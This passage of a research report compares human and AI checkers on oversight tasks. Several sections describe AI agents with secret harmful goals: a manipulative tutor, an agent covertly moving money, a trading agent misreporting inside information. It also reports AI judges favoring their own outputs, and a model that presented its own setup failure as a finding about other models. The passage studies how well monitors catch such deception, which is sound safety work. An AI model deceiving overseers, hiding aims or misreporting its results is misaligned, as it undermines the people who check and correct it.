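Only people were right on 8.9% of the items, and only the model was right on 27.9%. Always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 77.8%. People could have added the most on the three deception tasks, at the bottom of the table, which make up 19% of the items but a third of those that only people got right.

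On SHADE-Arena, however, both the people and the model were less accurate than a checker who called every agent suspicious would have been. Such a checker would have been right about 67% of the time, because 71 of the 106 transcripts the researchers used were labeled "deceptive".

### Where each side was right alone

The researchers then read the items on which people and the model disagreed. On FACTS Search, they counted 12 questions that only people answered correctly, one more than the accuracies imply. Each of the 12 needed a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film that a certain actress produced. The questions that only the model answered correctly required several linked facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. A person has to look up each fact in turn and can make a mistake at any step.

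In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posing as a helpful tutor tries to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught the assistant when it steered the conversation towards obtaining a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as study material. The researchers call this separation between people's and the model's catches nearly complete, but it is based on only 13 disagreements. The tutor had only three possible goals: to get the email address, to have the user click a link, or to have the user run code. The apparent contrast between social manipulation and technical threats may therefore only reflect a difference between the email scenario and the other two.

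The agents in SHADE-Arena had an ordinary office task and a secret harmful one. People noticed conduct resembling everyday fraud or misbehaviour, such as manipulating social media or emailing inappropriate content. GPT-5-mini detected small deviations from the instructions in routine work, such as a wrong amount in an allocation of funds. Finding these deviations is tedious for a person because it means comparing every action in a long record with the agent's instructions. People and the model disagreed on 38 of the 64 transcripts, a much larger share than on any other task, but the researchers do not report how many of the 38 fit this pattern.

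In the other datasets, people tended to do well on familiar material and questions that called for intuition, while the model tended to do better at retrieving details from long texts, calculation and obscure facts. These patterns are plausible but need to be tested on new items, because the researchers found them by reading the results.

### Closer scores in October

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance, for a total of 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each model's verdict was the most common of its five answers.

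Unassisted panels were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the panels were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have scored 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet. In the comparison with Gemini, only the panels were right on 13.2% of the items and only Gemini on 14.2%, and always choosing correctly between them would have scored 76.6%.

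The next table covers the 3,163 items that the researchers held back for testing their routing rules:

| Task | Items | People | Sonnet | Gemini | Perfect chooser (people and Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposed answers about cultures (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 71% | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Accepting or refusing tasks for a household robot (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 85% | 78% | 84% | 88% |
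| Choosing the reply a user preferred (Attune) | 412 | 46% | 53% | 49% | 70% |
| Judging whether a message is deceptive (Liar's Bench) | 371 | 47% | 47% | 43% | 62% |
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS Search) | 240 | 80% | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 238 | 40% | 49% | 47% | 61% |
| Records of agents that may be doing harm (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 61% | 69% | 72% | 85% |
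| When to treat groups of people differently (Difference Awareness) | 58 | 38% | 84% | 72% | 91% |

Some of the perfect chooser's lead is luck. Attune is a choice between two replies, and people and both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If two checkers guess independently between two answers, one is right and the other wrong half the time, and the perfect chooser gets credit for all of those cases. No real method could identify the lucky guess. Attune and Liar's Bench, another two-way choice with scores near 50%, supply about a third of the opportunity on the test items.

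People still complemented Sonnet better than Gemini did, even though people and Gemini were almost equally accurate on the test items, at 64.6% and 64.9%. Picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Gemini gave it would yield 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and people. This fits the error correlations given earlier, which were 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

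Sonnet and Gemini come from different developers, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share even more errors. In the photograph test by Tan and colleagues, the models' errors were even more strongly correlated, and all four models missed the same 39% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, the four would have missed only about 10% in common.

### Why the gap shrank between the studies

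The model led people by 19 points in May and by about 3 in October. Much of the change comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. In May, they looked for tasks with evidence that AI substantially outperforms lay people on a large portion of the items. In October, they required tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. Because of this selection, neither gap estimates how people and models compare on everyday work.

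The October rule excluded some checking tasks because models were already too good at them. The screening model scored 95.8% at finding backdoors hidden in programs and 96% on a set of attempts to cheat at a task. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets, and the most common reason for dropping one was a near-perfect model score.

Less overlap between errors does not explain the larger opportunity in October. The opportunity depends on three quantities:

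opportunity = P(human right) × P(model wrong) − excess joint error

The published figures give

May: 0.499 × 0.311 − 0.066 = 0.089

October, with Sonnet: 0.625 × 0.347 − 0.090 = 0.127

Human and model errors overlapped more in October than in May, with a phi of about 0.39 over all items, up from 0.28. The opportunity still grew because people made fewer errors and the model made more. Low error overlap is of limited use if a partner makes too many errors.

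The choice of tasks doesn't fully explain the difference, because people also did better on the three sources that both studies report. Human accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on FACTS Search, from 42% to 61% on SHADE-Arena and from 30% to 40% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The test items were not identical and the SHADE-Arena samples are small, but both studies used panels of three people from Prolific. Scores for "lay people" can evidently shift by ten points or more depending on who is recruited, the interface and the instructions.

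### Unsafe tasks for a household robot

In SafeAgentBench, people and models read tasks for a household robot and decide whether the robot should carry out or refuse each one. Among tasks that specify the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted.

Taken alone, this comparison makes people look better than they were, because they also refused more of the safe tasks:

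| | Unsafe tasks | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People refused, Sonnet accepted | 48 | 15 |
| Sonnet refused, people accepted | 2 | 1 |

People refused 63 tasks that Sonnet accepted, and they were right about three-quarters of them. People were stricter than Sonnet, which was too willing to let the robot proceed. Some of the difference might disappear if Sonnet were told to be more cautious, although it would probably also refuse more safe tasks. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

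The human advantage was smaller against Gemini, which was less permissive. People refused 20 unsafe tasks that Gemini accepted, and Gemini refused 8 that people accepted. When they disagreed on safe tasks, people were right 13 times and Gemini 14 times.

People may have recognised more of the dangers because they have experience of kitchens and appliances, but the data can't confirm this. All the unassisted verdicts on these tasks came from 11 people, who must have judged about 175 tasks each. The 48-to-2 result may partly reflect how cautious those 11 people were. The researchers also found a debatable label on a task about slicing a potato "without guidance", which the robot was supposed to refuse.

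### False accusations of deception

On Liar's Bench, the models erred in the opposite direction. The checker reads an exchange and judges whether the AI assistant's last message is deceptive. In one group of items, an AI trading agent receives inside information and then reports to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people wrongly called 2 deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also identified 4 deceptive reports that people missed, and people found none that Sonnet missed. The results for Gemini were similar. People were right in 21 of the 24 disagreements about honest reports, and Gemini was right in all 4 about deceptive ones.

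When Sonnet accused an agent and people did not, Sonnet was wrong 31 times out of 35. Investigating only the accusations that a panel of people agreed with would save the effort of investigating those 31 honest agents, but would miss the 4 deceptive ones. That is a bad choice if missing a deceptive agent is much worse than investigating an honest one.

Some of the "honest" labels are also debatable. In one report, the agent listed the tip among its reasons but denied having acted directly on it. The report was labeled honest because the agent disclosed the tip. Both models classified it as deceptive, and a careful human auditor might do the same.

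Sonnet was too lenient about robots and too harsh about trading reports, so making it stricter or more lenient overall would not bring it closer to people on both.

### More than one true answer

In CulturalBench, the checker marks each of several proposed answers to a question about a culture as true or false. More than one may be true, but 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one. Who was right in a disagreement depended heavily on how many answers the model had accepted:

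| The model marked as true | People right, model wrong | Model right, people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: more than one answer | 96 | 23 |
| Sonnet: exactly one answer | 20 | 133 |
| Gemini: more than one answer | 187 | 37 |
| Gemini: exactly one answer | 12 | 117 |

This suggests using the human verdict whenever the model accepts more than one answer. On these questions, this easy routing rule would have corrected a net 73 of Sonnet's verdicts (6% of the dataset) and a net 150 of Gemini's (12%). But the rule comes from looking at the results, and it relies on a quirk of the dataset. Telling the model that usually only one answer is true might bring much of the same gain without any human work.

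### Assistance made people repeat the model's errors

Both studies also tested whether seeing a model's work helps people. In the May study, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, but only on items where the model's confidence was low, because a routing system would send those items to people. In the October study, one group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. Another group saw the task after Gemini had divided it into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about.

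The table shows human accuracy without and with help. The May figures are for individuals on 122 items, and the October figures are for panels on all 3,957:

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's top two answers (May) | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% | 28.4% → 38.3% |
| Sonnet's top three answers (October) | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Gemini's subtasks (October) | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

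In October, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The opportunity fell from 12.7% of all items to about 7% with Sonnet's answers, and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's subtasks.

The May results are less discouraging. With the model's help, people improved a great deal on items it got right. They did not get worse on items it got wrong, and their small gain there could be chance. Their accuracy had less room to fall, since without help they were right on only 19% of those items. The model could also search the web and run code to prepare its suggestions. Even so, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time on the items it got wrong.

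In October, the models could not search when assisting people, but they could when answering FACTS Search and CulturalBench on their own. That probably explains much of the largest drop in accuracy, which was 26 points on FACTS Search among people who saw Sonnet's candidates. With the same help, people's accuracy on Difference Awareness, which had been very low, rose by more than 30 points.

Showing people several candidate answers rarely helped them recognise when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong, although that was its purpose. When the preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. The order was random and Sonnet's confidence was hidden, so people may have inferred its preference from the rationales. In one exchange, an assistant denied having information about the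 user that it had evidently just used. All three unassisted people called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included a confident argument that the denial was truthful and a weaker one that it was not, and two of the three people who saw them accepted the denial.

AI assistance misled people less in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams in a question-answering contest. The advice misled teams on only 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. Forming an answer before weighing the advice may have protected them. But when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.

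Explanations may make matters worse. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation often agreed with the model when it was right but recovered least often when it was wrong, although the differences between forms of help were not significant. In another part of the work, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but not more accurate. Showing evidence without a verdict, which Jain and colleagues tested, looks like the best option so far, but neither the May study nor Shi and colleagues tried it.

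### How splitting a task lost the question

The May study tested a second kind of assistance. GPT-5-mini divided each task into an average of nine subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, and passed the rest, about a fifth, to a person. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked on some tasks made up of separate lookups. On 20 factual questions, accuracy rose from 45% for people alone to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, it fell from 50% to 8%, because solving them meant weighing several technical constraints at once. In some of these cases, the model answered every subtask with high confidence, including those it got wrong, and no subtasks went to a person.

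On the deception tasks, the final answer was wrong for all 17 transcripts. The task was to decide whether the assistant had behaved suspiciously, but the model split the topic of the conversation into subtasks. A chat in which a tutor talked about gardening while pursuing a hidden aim became ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats. A record of an agent secretly moving money became 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments. The model answered all 14 itself, and none was about whether the agent was doing something it shouldn't.

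The final verdict could be worthless even if each subtask answer were correct, because deception often depends on how the steps relate to one another and to the instructions. For example, a payment may look normal until someone asks who authorised it. The human raters could see the original question, but they gave their input on the subtasks, and the model wrote the final verdict from the answers.

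Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it, and the complete failure did not recur. People who worked with Gemini's subtasks were right on 72% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, compared with about 61% for unassisted people. But Gemini alone also scored 72%, so the subtasks mainly brought people up to Gemini's level.

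Subtasks can also lead people to different wrong answers. One factual task was to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the interface showed only its subtasks. Three raters each started from a different fact Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

On CulturalBench, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks and had left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing a finished answer in pieces. In an example from Attune, every subtask restated Gemini's preference for one of the two replies, and all three raters ended up agreeing with it.

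### Routing captured little of the opportunity

In the May study, the best routing rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a gain of four items out of 952. Always choosing correctly between the model and people would have gained 85. The rule sent only 9 of those 85 items to people. The model's confidence on the 85 averaged 0.65, lower than on items it got right (0.77 to 0.81) but higher than on items that both it and people got wrong (0.52). Low confidence was therefore more likely to indicate a question that was hard for everyone than one that a person could answer. Even the best threshold, chosen with the answers known, would have reached only 69.5%.

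Confidence did not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones on the deception tasks. The researchers computed it in 39 ways, including the model's own estimates, the agreement among its repeated answers and various statistical corrections. The best of these had an AUROC of 0.81 on a mixed sample of 191 items, but all of them were at about 0.50, which is chance, on the 306 deception transcripts. Recalibration can't fix this because it can't separate right and wrong verdicts that have the same score.

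Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Routing still scored an average of 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better. That is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows in advance which will be better on a given dataset. Across all test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone, of a possible 12-point gain.

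Routing did work on FACTS Search. Sonnet scored 81.2% and people scored 80.4%, while the best routing rule reached 86.2%, halfway from Sonnet's score to the perfect chooser's 91.2%. This fits Jain and colleagues' result in fact-checking, so their success with routing may be largely specific to factual questions.

The worst failures were on safety and deception tasks, where the model was often wrong without any sign of uncertainty. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people rightly refused, all five of Sonnet's answers accepted the task, so no rule based on disagreement among its answers would have sent these tasks to a person. Across SafeAgentBench, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, routing questions to people by answer consistency and routing them by question content both missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with only 3–4% on the other five datasets.

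Even when a model gave inconsistent answers, people were not always the better choice. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people won 33 of the 50 disagreements on CulturalBench but only 11 of 28 on the reasoning puzzles.

### The May patterns as routing rules

If people and models have different strengths, a router could read each question and send it to whichever is better suited to answer it. Shi and colleagues tested this by writing the patterns from the May study into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then decided who should answer each item. GPT-5.4-mini also gave the AI's answers. Averaged over the eight datasets, the system scored 1.1 points below the model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Liar's Bench it scored significantly higher than the model, by about 5 points, but still lower than people alone. On CulturalBench it scored about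 7 points lower than the model.

The researchers conclude that the patterns did not appear to carry over and that each side's strengths may be specific to the domain. For factual questions, though, the instructions did not match the May study's findings. In May, people did better on single lookups and the model did better on chains of several facts. The instructions sent both kinds of question to people whenever each fact was easy to find online, so the router gave people 98% of the FACTS Search questions. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether that pattern carries over. It tests the rules on social manipulation and everyday fraud more fairly, but the October datasets contained few cases to which those rules applied.

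Signals from inside a model may predict whether its answers are correct better than its stated confidence does. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on to the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. On two of the deception datasets from the May study, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the consistency of five answers. So the failure of GPT-5-mini's confidence on such tasks is not inevitable. But the add-on did not reliably improve routing in October. On several datasets it sent almost every item to people, so it was in effect choosing between people and the model for the whole dataset rather than for each item.

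### Raters, models and data

The raters in both studies were lay people who worked through many unfamiliar tasks in about an hour. Experts such as security auditors or scientists might catch quite different errors. GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are small or mid-sized models, and stronger ones were available by October. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but neither study shows whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

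The October comparisons of assisted and unassisted people are observational. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate rounds in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning participants at random. Within each dataset, different people took part in each condition, so part of the apparent effect of assistance could come from who signed up. The May gain from routing is too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

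Small technical faults had large effects. On CulturalBench, the program that read participants' answers silently discarded 25.8% of those from unassisted people because they were typed in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from people who worked with Gemini's subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit until the researchers fixed the program. In the May study, the correct answer to every GPQA Diamond question was the first option. People chose the first option 38% of the time on those questions and 21% on other multiple-choice questions, so their GPQA Diamond score of 44% may be too high.

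The labels on SHADE-Arena affect the comparison most directly. A transcript counts as deceptive only if the agent completed its secret task, so an agent that tried to do harm and failed counts as innocent. Shi and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked for examples of over-reliance. In one example, people seemed to have been wrong to follow the model's verdict of "suspicious", but the transcript contained exactly the data leak the model had described.

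## Which kinds of error each side catches

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) concluded that human and AI errors are "systematically non-overlapping across task types". The paper's numbers support a weaker claim. People and GPT-5-mini were wrong together more often than chance would produce, but which side was right more often when they disagreed varied with the kind of task.

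The table compares ten kinds of error across all the experiments. Evidence counts as strong if it comes from a large or repeated comparison, and as weak if it comes from a few dozen items, a few raters, or a pattern researchers noticed only afterwards.

| Kind of error | Who catches more | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible implausibility, such as a deformed hand | People | People located and described every conspicuous defect in generated pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53% | Strong for conspicuous defects |
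| Physical danger in everyday tasks | People | People alone refused 48 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet alone 2 | Weak: 11 raters, who also refused more safe tasks |
| Social manipulation | Possibly people | People caught a tutor seeking an email address, the model caught technical threats | Very weak: 13 disagreements |
| Missing or needless content | People, if it depends on what a project needs | Three agents together raised 6.9% of reviewers' concerns about instruction files | Moderate: DeepSeek-R1 caught all 12 omissions in radiology reports |
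| Stale facts | Unclear | 2.8% of human comments on instruction files, 0.2% of AI comments | Weak: shares of comments, not catch rates |
| Multi-step lookups | Models | GPT-5-mini alone was right on 42 factual questions, people alone on 11 | Moderate: Sonnet and people later scored about the same |
| Details in long text | Models | GPT-5-mini alone was right on 51 questions about long stories, people alone on 16 | Moderate: one dataset, lay readers |
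| Arithmetic and logic slips | Models, against lay people | Models led on reasoning puzzles in both multi-task studies | Moderate for logic, weak for arithmetic |
| Known bug patterns | Models, against hired contractors | Claude Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs reviewers had missed, but missed 20% of those they had caught | Strong that models add catches, weaker on who catches more |
| Subtle false proof steps | About even | GPT-5 and a second human grader each matched about 90% of the labels | Moderate: verdicts only, mostly school competitions |

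The people were lay raters in some rows and professionals in others, so a lead for models doesn't mean they would beat an expert. In the rows on lookups, long texts and logic, people and models mostly answered questions rather than checking someone else's answers.

### Five categories of misinformation

Differences between the rows may partly reflect different raters and models. In *Who Detects Better?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared intellectual, common-sense, reasoning, misleading and logical errors within one study. They wrote 346 questions containing misinformation of these kinds and put them to 251 people and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

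The models were generally more accurate than the people, though the models' answers lacked depth where the judgement required reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the different response patterns to models relying on statistical correlations and people relying on context and specialist knowledge. This is a hypothesis, because accuracy scores can't show how a checker reached a verdict. It also doesn't explain why context and knowledge didn't make people more accurate than the models.

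The study also sorted the replies into affirmation, negation, hesitation, questioning and off-topic reactions. The distinction is useful because a hesitant reply may still alert a reader to a problem, while an affirmation passes the error on. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, describes a worse case in which a model went along with a false claim and invented an authoritative verification of it.

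### Experience of the world and of a task's purpose

One explanation for the human strengths in the table is that people know how the physical and social world works. The best evidence for this comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense, a visual benchmark by the start-ups Elorian and Scale AI. It has 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 476*).

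However, the two most common mistakes were missing a detail that decided the answer (21% of failures) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). These are mostly errors of perception, so at least some of the human lead comes from seeing better rather than knowing more about the objects.

People may also understand the purpose of a task better than models do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who remembered what the pilot was meant to measure would probably have suspected the setup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the next version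 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Models may be able to learn some of this. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' papers. Model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. But after training on the ratings, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, beat the leading models by up to 27% and reached the consistency of human peer reviewers. So part of what looks like human experience is information about what people value, which the other models lacked.

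Several results don't fit the idea that common sense is a human speciality. Sonnet did far better than lay panels on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. People in Tan and colleagues' photograph test mistook normal creases in receipts for signs of forgery. Everyone handles receipts, but experience can mislead a checker who has a strong but wrong idea of what normal looks like.

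### Memory, patience and breadth

The models' lead on long stories and chains of lookups suggests that they hold more text in memory and don't get tired or careless. If carelessness explains the human errors, a vote among several people should remove many of them, because different people make mistakes in different places.

Results from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues allow a rough test of whether people make the same errors. Taking the majority answer of three people instead of one person's answer raised accuracy from 58.5% to 69.4% on factual questions that needed a search, and from 51.5% to 61.1% on long stories, so many of the errors there were evidently individual slips. On chats with an assistant that may be lying, the majority was right 73.3% of the time, the same as one person. If people's errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 82% of the time. People tended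 to be fooled by the same chats, and more patience would probably not have helped much.

People did far better than models on tedious visual tasks, such as following a tangled rope past a row of labels. Any advantage models have in persistence applies mainly to text.

Breadth of knowledge better explains GPT-5-mini's lead over lay people on specialist academic questions and graduate-level science. But models don't necessarily know more than the relevant expert. In Lojban, a language with few texts to learn from, one human expert outscored every model but one.

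### The cost of checking

A third explanation is that people and models each miss the errors that are hardest for them to check. For a person, checking is usually hard because it takes time, and every further action in a long record adds to the reading. For a model, checking may be hard because it requires something its tools make difficult, such as looking at a picture again or operating a program with a graphical interface.

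The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a GPT-5.5 agent that faked a 3D render. To catch the fake, a reviewer has to open the project and inspect the geometry. A model judge won't do this if it can't reliably operate the software, and on work of this kind it has the same limits as the agent it is grading.

Experiments that made checking easier provide the best support for the idea that checkers miss errors because checking takes too much effort. Ready-made evidence helped Prolific raters check facts, access to the whole repository helped OpenAI's code reviewer, and image-analysis programs helped coding agents with long visual searches. The checkers gained access to information or an easier way to examine it, while their knowledge of the world stayed the same. Without such an experiment, the explanation is too easy to apply, because one can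 say after almost any failure that the check took too much effort.

Some of the differences in the table may be differences in strictness, which better instructions could reduce, rather than in what a checker can notice. The effort of checking doesn't explain the disagreements about household robots, because Sonnet accepted many unsafe tasks that take only seconds to read. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 missed nearly every conspicuous picture defect but cleared every real photograph. In both cases, the model objected only when the evidence was strong. With the trading reports, Sonnet objected on too little evidence.

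### Models that make the same mistakes

If cost, knowledge and strictness differ between people and models, they should differ less between one model and another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

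A model answering a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

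Here, a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, always choosing one option with full certainty, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Their expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 × ⅓ = 0.58. If both are right on 66% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, their observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.18 / 0.42, about 0.43. A CAPA of zero would mean they agree no more than unrelated models do. Unlike phi, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and distinguishes a near tie between options from a confident choice.

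Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's similarity to the judges and its true accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

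A judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the models it scored, at 0.84 on average. Some of this comes from accuracy, since accurate models resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

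Models become more similar as they improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher in the more accurate groups. It rose only slightly with question difficulty, so hard questions don't seem to explain the trend.

Kim and colleagues, in their study of correlated errors, found the same trend with a simpler measure. On a leaderboard with 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In their regressions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on this leaderboard when both models came from the same company, and 2.2 points higher on a smaller leaderboard. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on the larger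 leaderboard and 13.5 on the smaller one. Using a judge from another company therefore removes some of the overlap in errors, but the overlap can increase by as much again if the judge is very accurate.

Models from different companies don't always make errors independently either. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

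Mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the trend. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that answers that question correctly is marked wrong, and these false errors make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors. It is unclear how much of the trend this explains.

### Preference for their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than other judges or people do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge placed its own answers closer to first than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This comparison largely separates bias from quality, because the other judges also rank good answers highly. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel ranked last, favoured their own.

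Researchers disagree about what causes models to prefer their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that training models to recognise their own text better or worse changed their self-preference accordingly, which suggests that recognition is a cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) treats the link as correlational. A model may write in a certain style because it rates that style highly, or it may prefer whatever is familiar. The cause matters in practice because hiding an author's name does not remove a preference for a shared style.

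A model's close relative is not a neutral judge of its output either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models as judges of text about images. All the judges favored their own text, and in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favored its relative's text.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Choosing the worse answer is more harmful than overrating one of two equally good answers, because the judge discards the better one. A model with a poor sense of quality could make the same choice without favoring its own work.

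People have a comparable bias. The scientists in Evans's survey favoured ideas that resembled their own. But a person checking a model's work usually didn't learn to write from the same data, so the model's mistakes are less likely to be ones that person would also make.

### What a less accurate person can add

A second checker is useful when it is right on cases the first gets wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, so the more accurate of two candidates for second checker can be the less useful one.

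Suppose a model gives 1,000 right-or-wrong verdicts and 200 of them are wrong. The table compares three possible partners for the model. Their accuracies are invented, but the correlations are those Shi and colleagues found between two models (0.60) and between people and models (0.41). Rearranging the formula for phi gives the share of items that both checkers get wrong.

| Partner | Accuracy | Correlation | Errors it could correct, of 200 | Correct verdicts it would dispute, of 800 |
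|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 85% | 0.60 | 84 | 34 |
| Person | 80% | 0.41 | 94 | 94 |
| Less accurate person | 70% | 0.41 | 65 | 165 |

The person who is right 80% of the time could correct ten more errors than the second model, even though the model is more accurate. At about 77% accuracy, the person and the model would correct the same number. At 70%, the lower correlation no longer makes up for the person's own mistakes.

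The person's corrections are also harder to use. When the second model disputes a verdict, it is right 71% of the time, so the simplest policy is to accept its answer. The person, though more accurate, is right in only half of their disputes, so someone has to work out which half before the extra corrections can be used.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared specially trained models with senior experts on 89 items about the quality of social science research. The models were right on 62.9% of the items, and a majority of the experts on 41.6%. The experts were right on 13 of the 33 items the models got wrong (39%) and on 43% of those the models got right. The two sets of errors were almost unrelated, with a phi of about 0.03. This doesn't show that the experts had any special skill at the models' weak points, because guesses would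 also be unrelated to the models' errors.

Evidence from medicine gives some support for pairing models with humans. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 clinical cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled the doctors' errors. It also warns that doctors and models may both get hard or ambiguous cases wrong, though for different reasons, and recommends that each hospital measure how much their errors overlap on its own cases.

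Overlapping errors are a greater obstacle in forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and models tended to err in the same direction, quite strongly on one set of questions. The researchers changed the models' instructions to try to make the errors offset one another, but only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. The gains from combining forecasts were small in any case, because the human forecasts were much better than the model's.

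Working with a model's help can also make a person's errors more like the model's. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted people were right on 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for household robots. Those who saw Sonnet's suggested answers were right on 81.2%, and those who saw Gemini's subtasks on 84.9%. Spotting these dangers was one of the few things people did better than either model, and both kinds of help made them worse at it.

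### Differences that have shrunk and differences that have lasted

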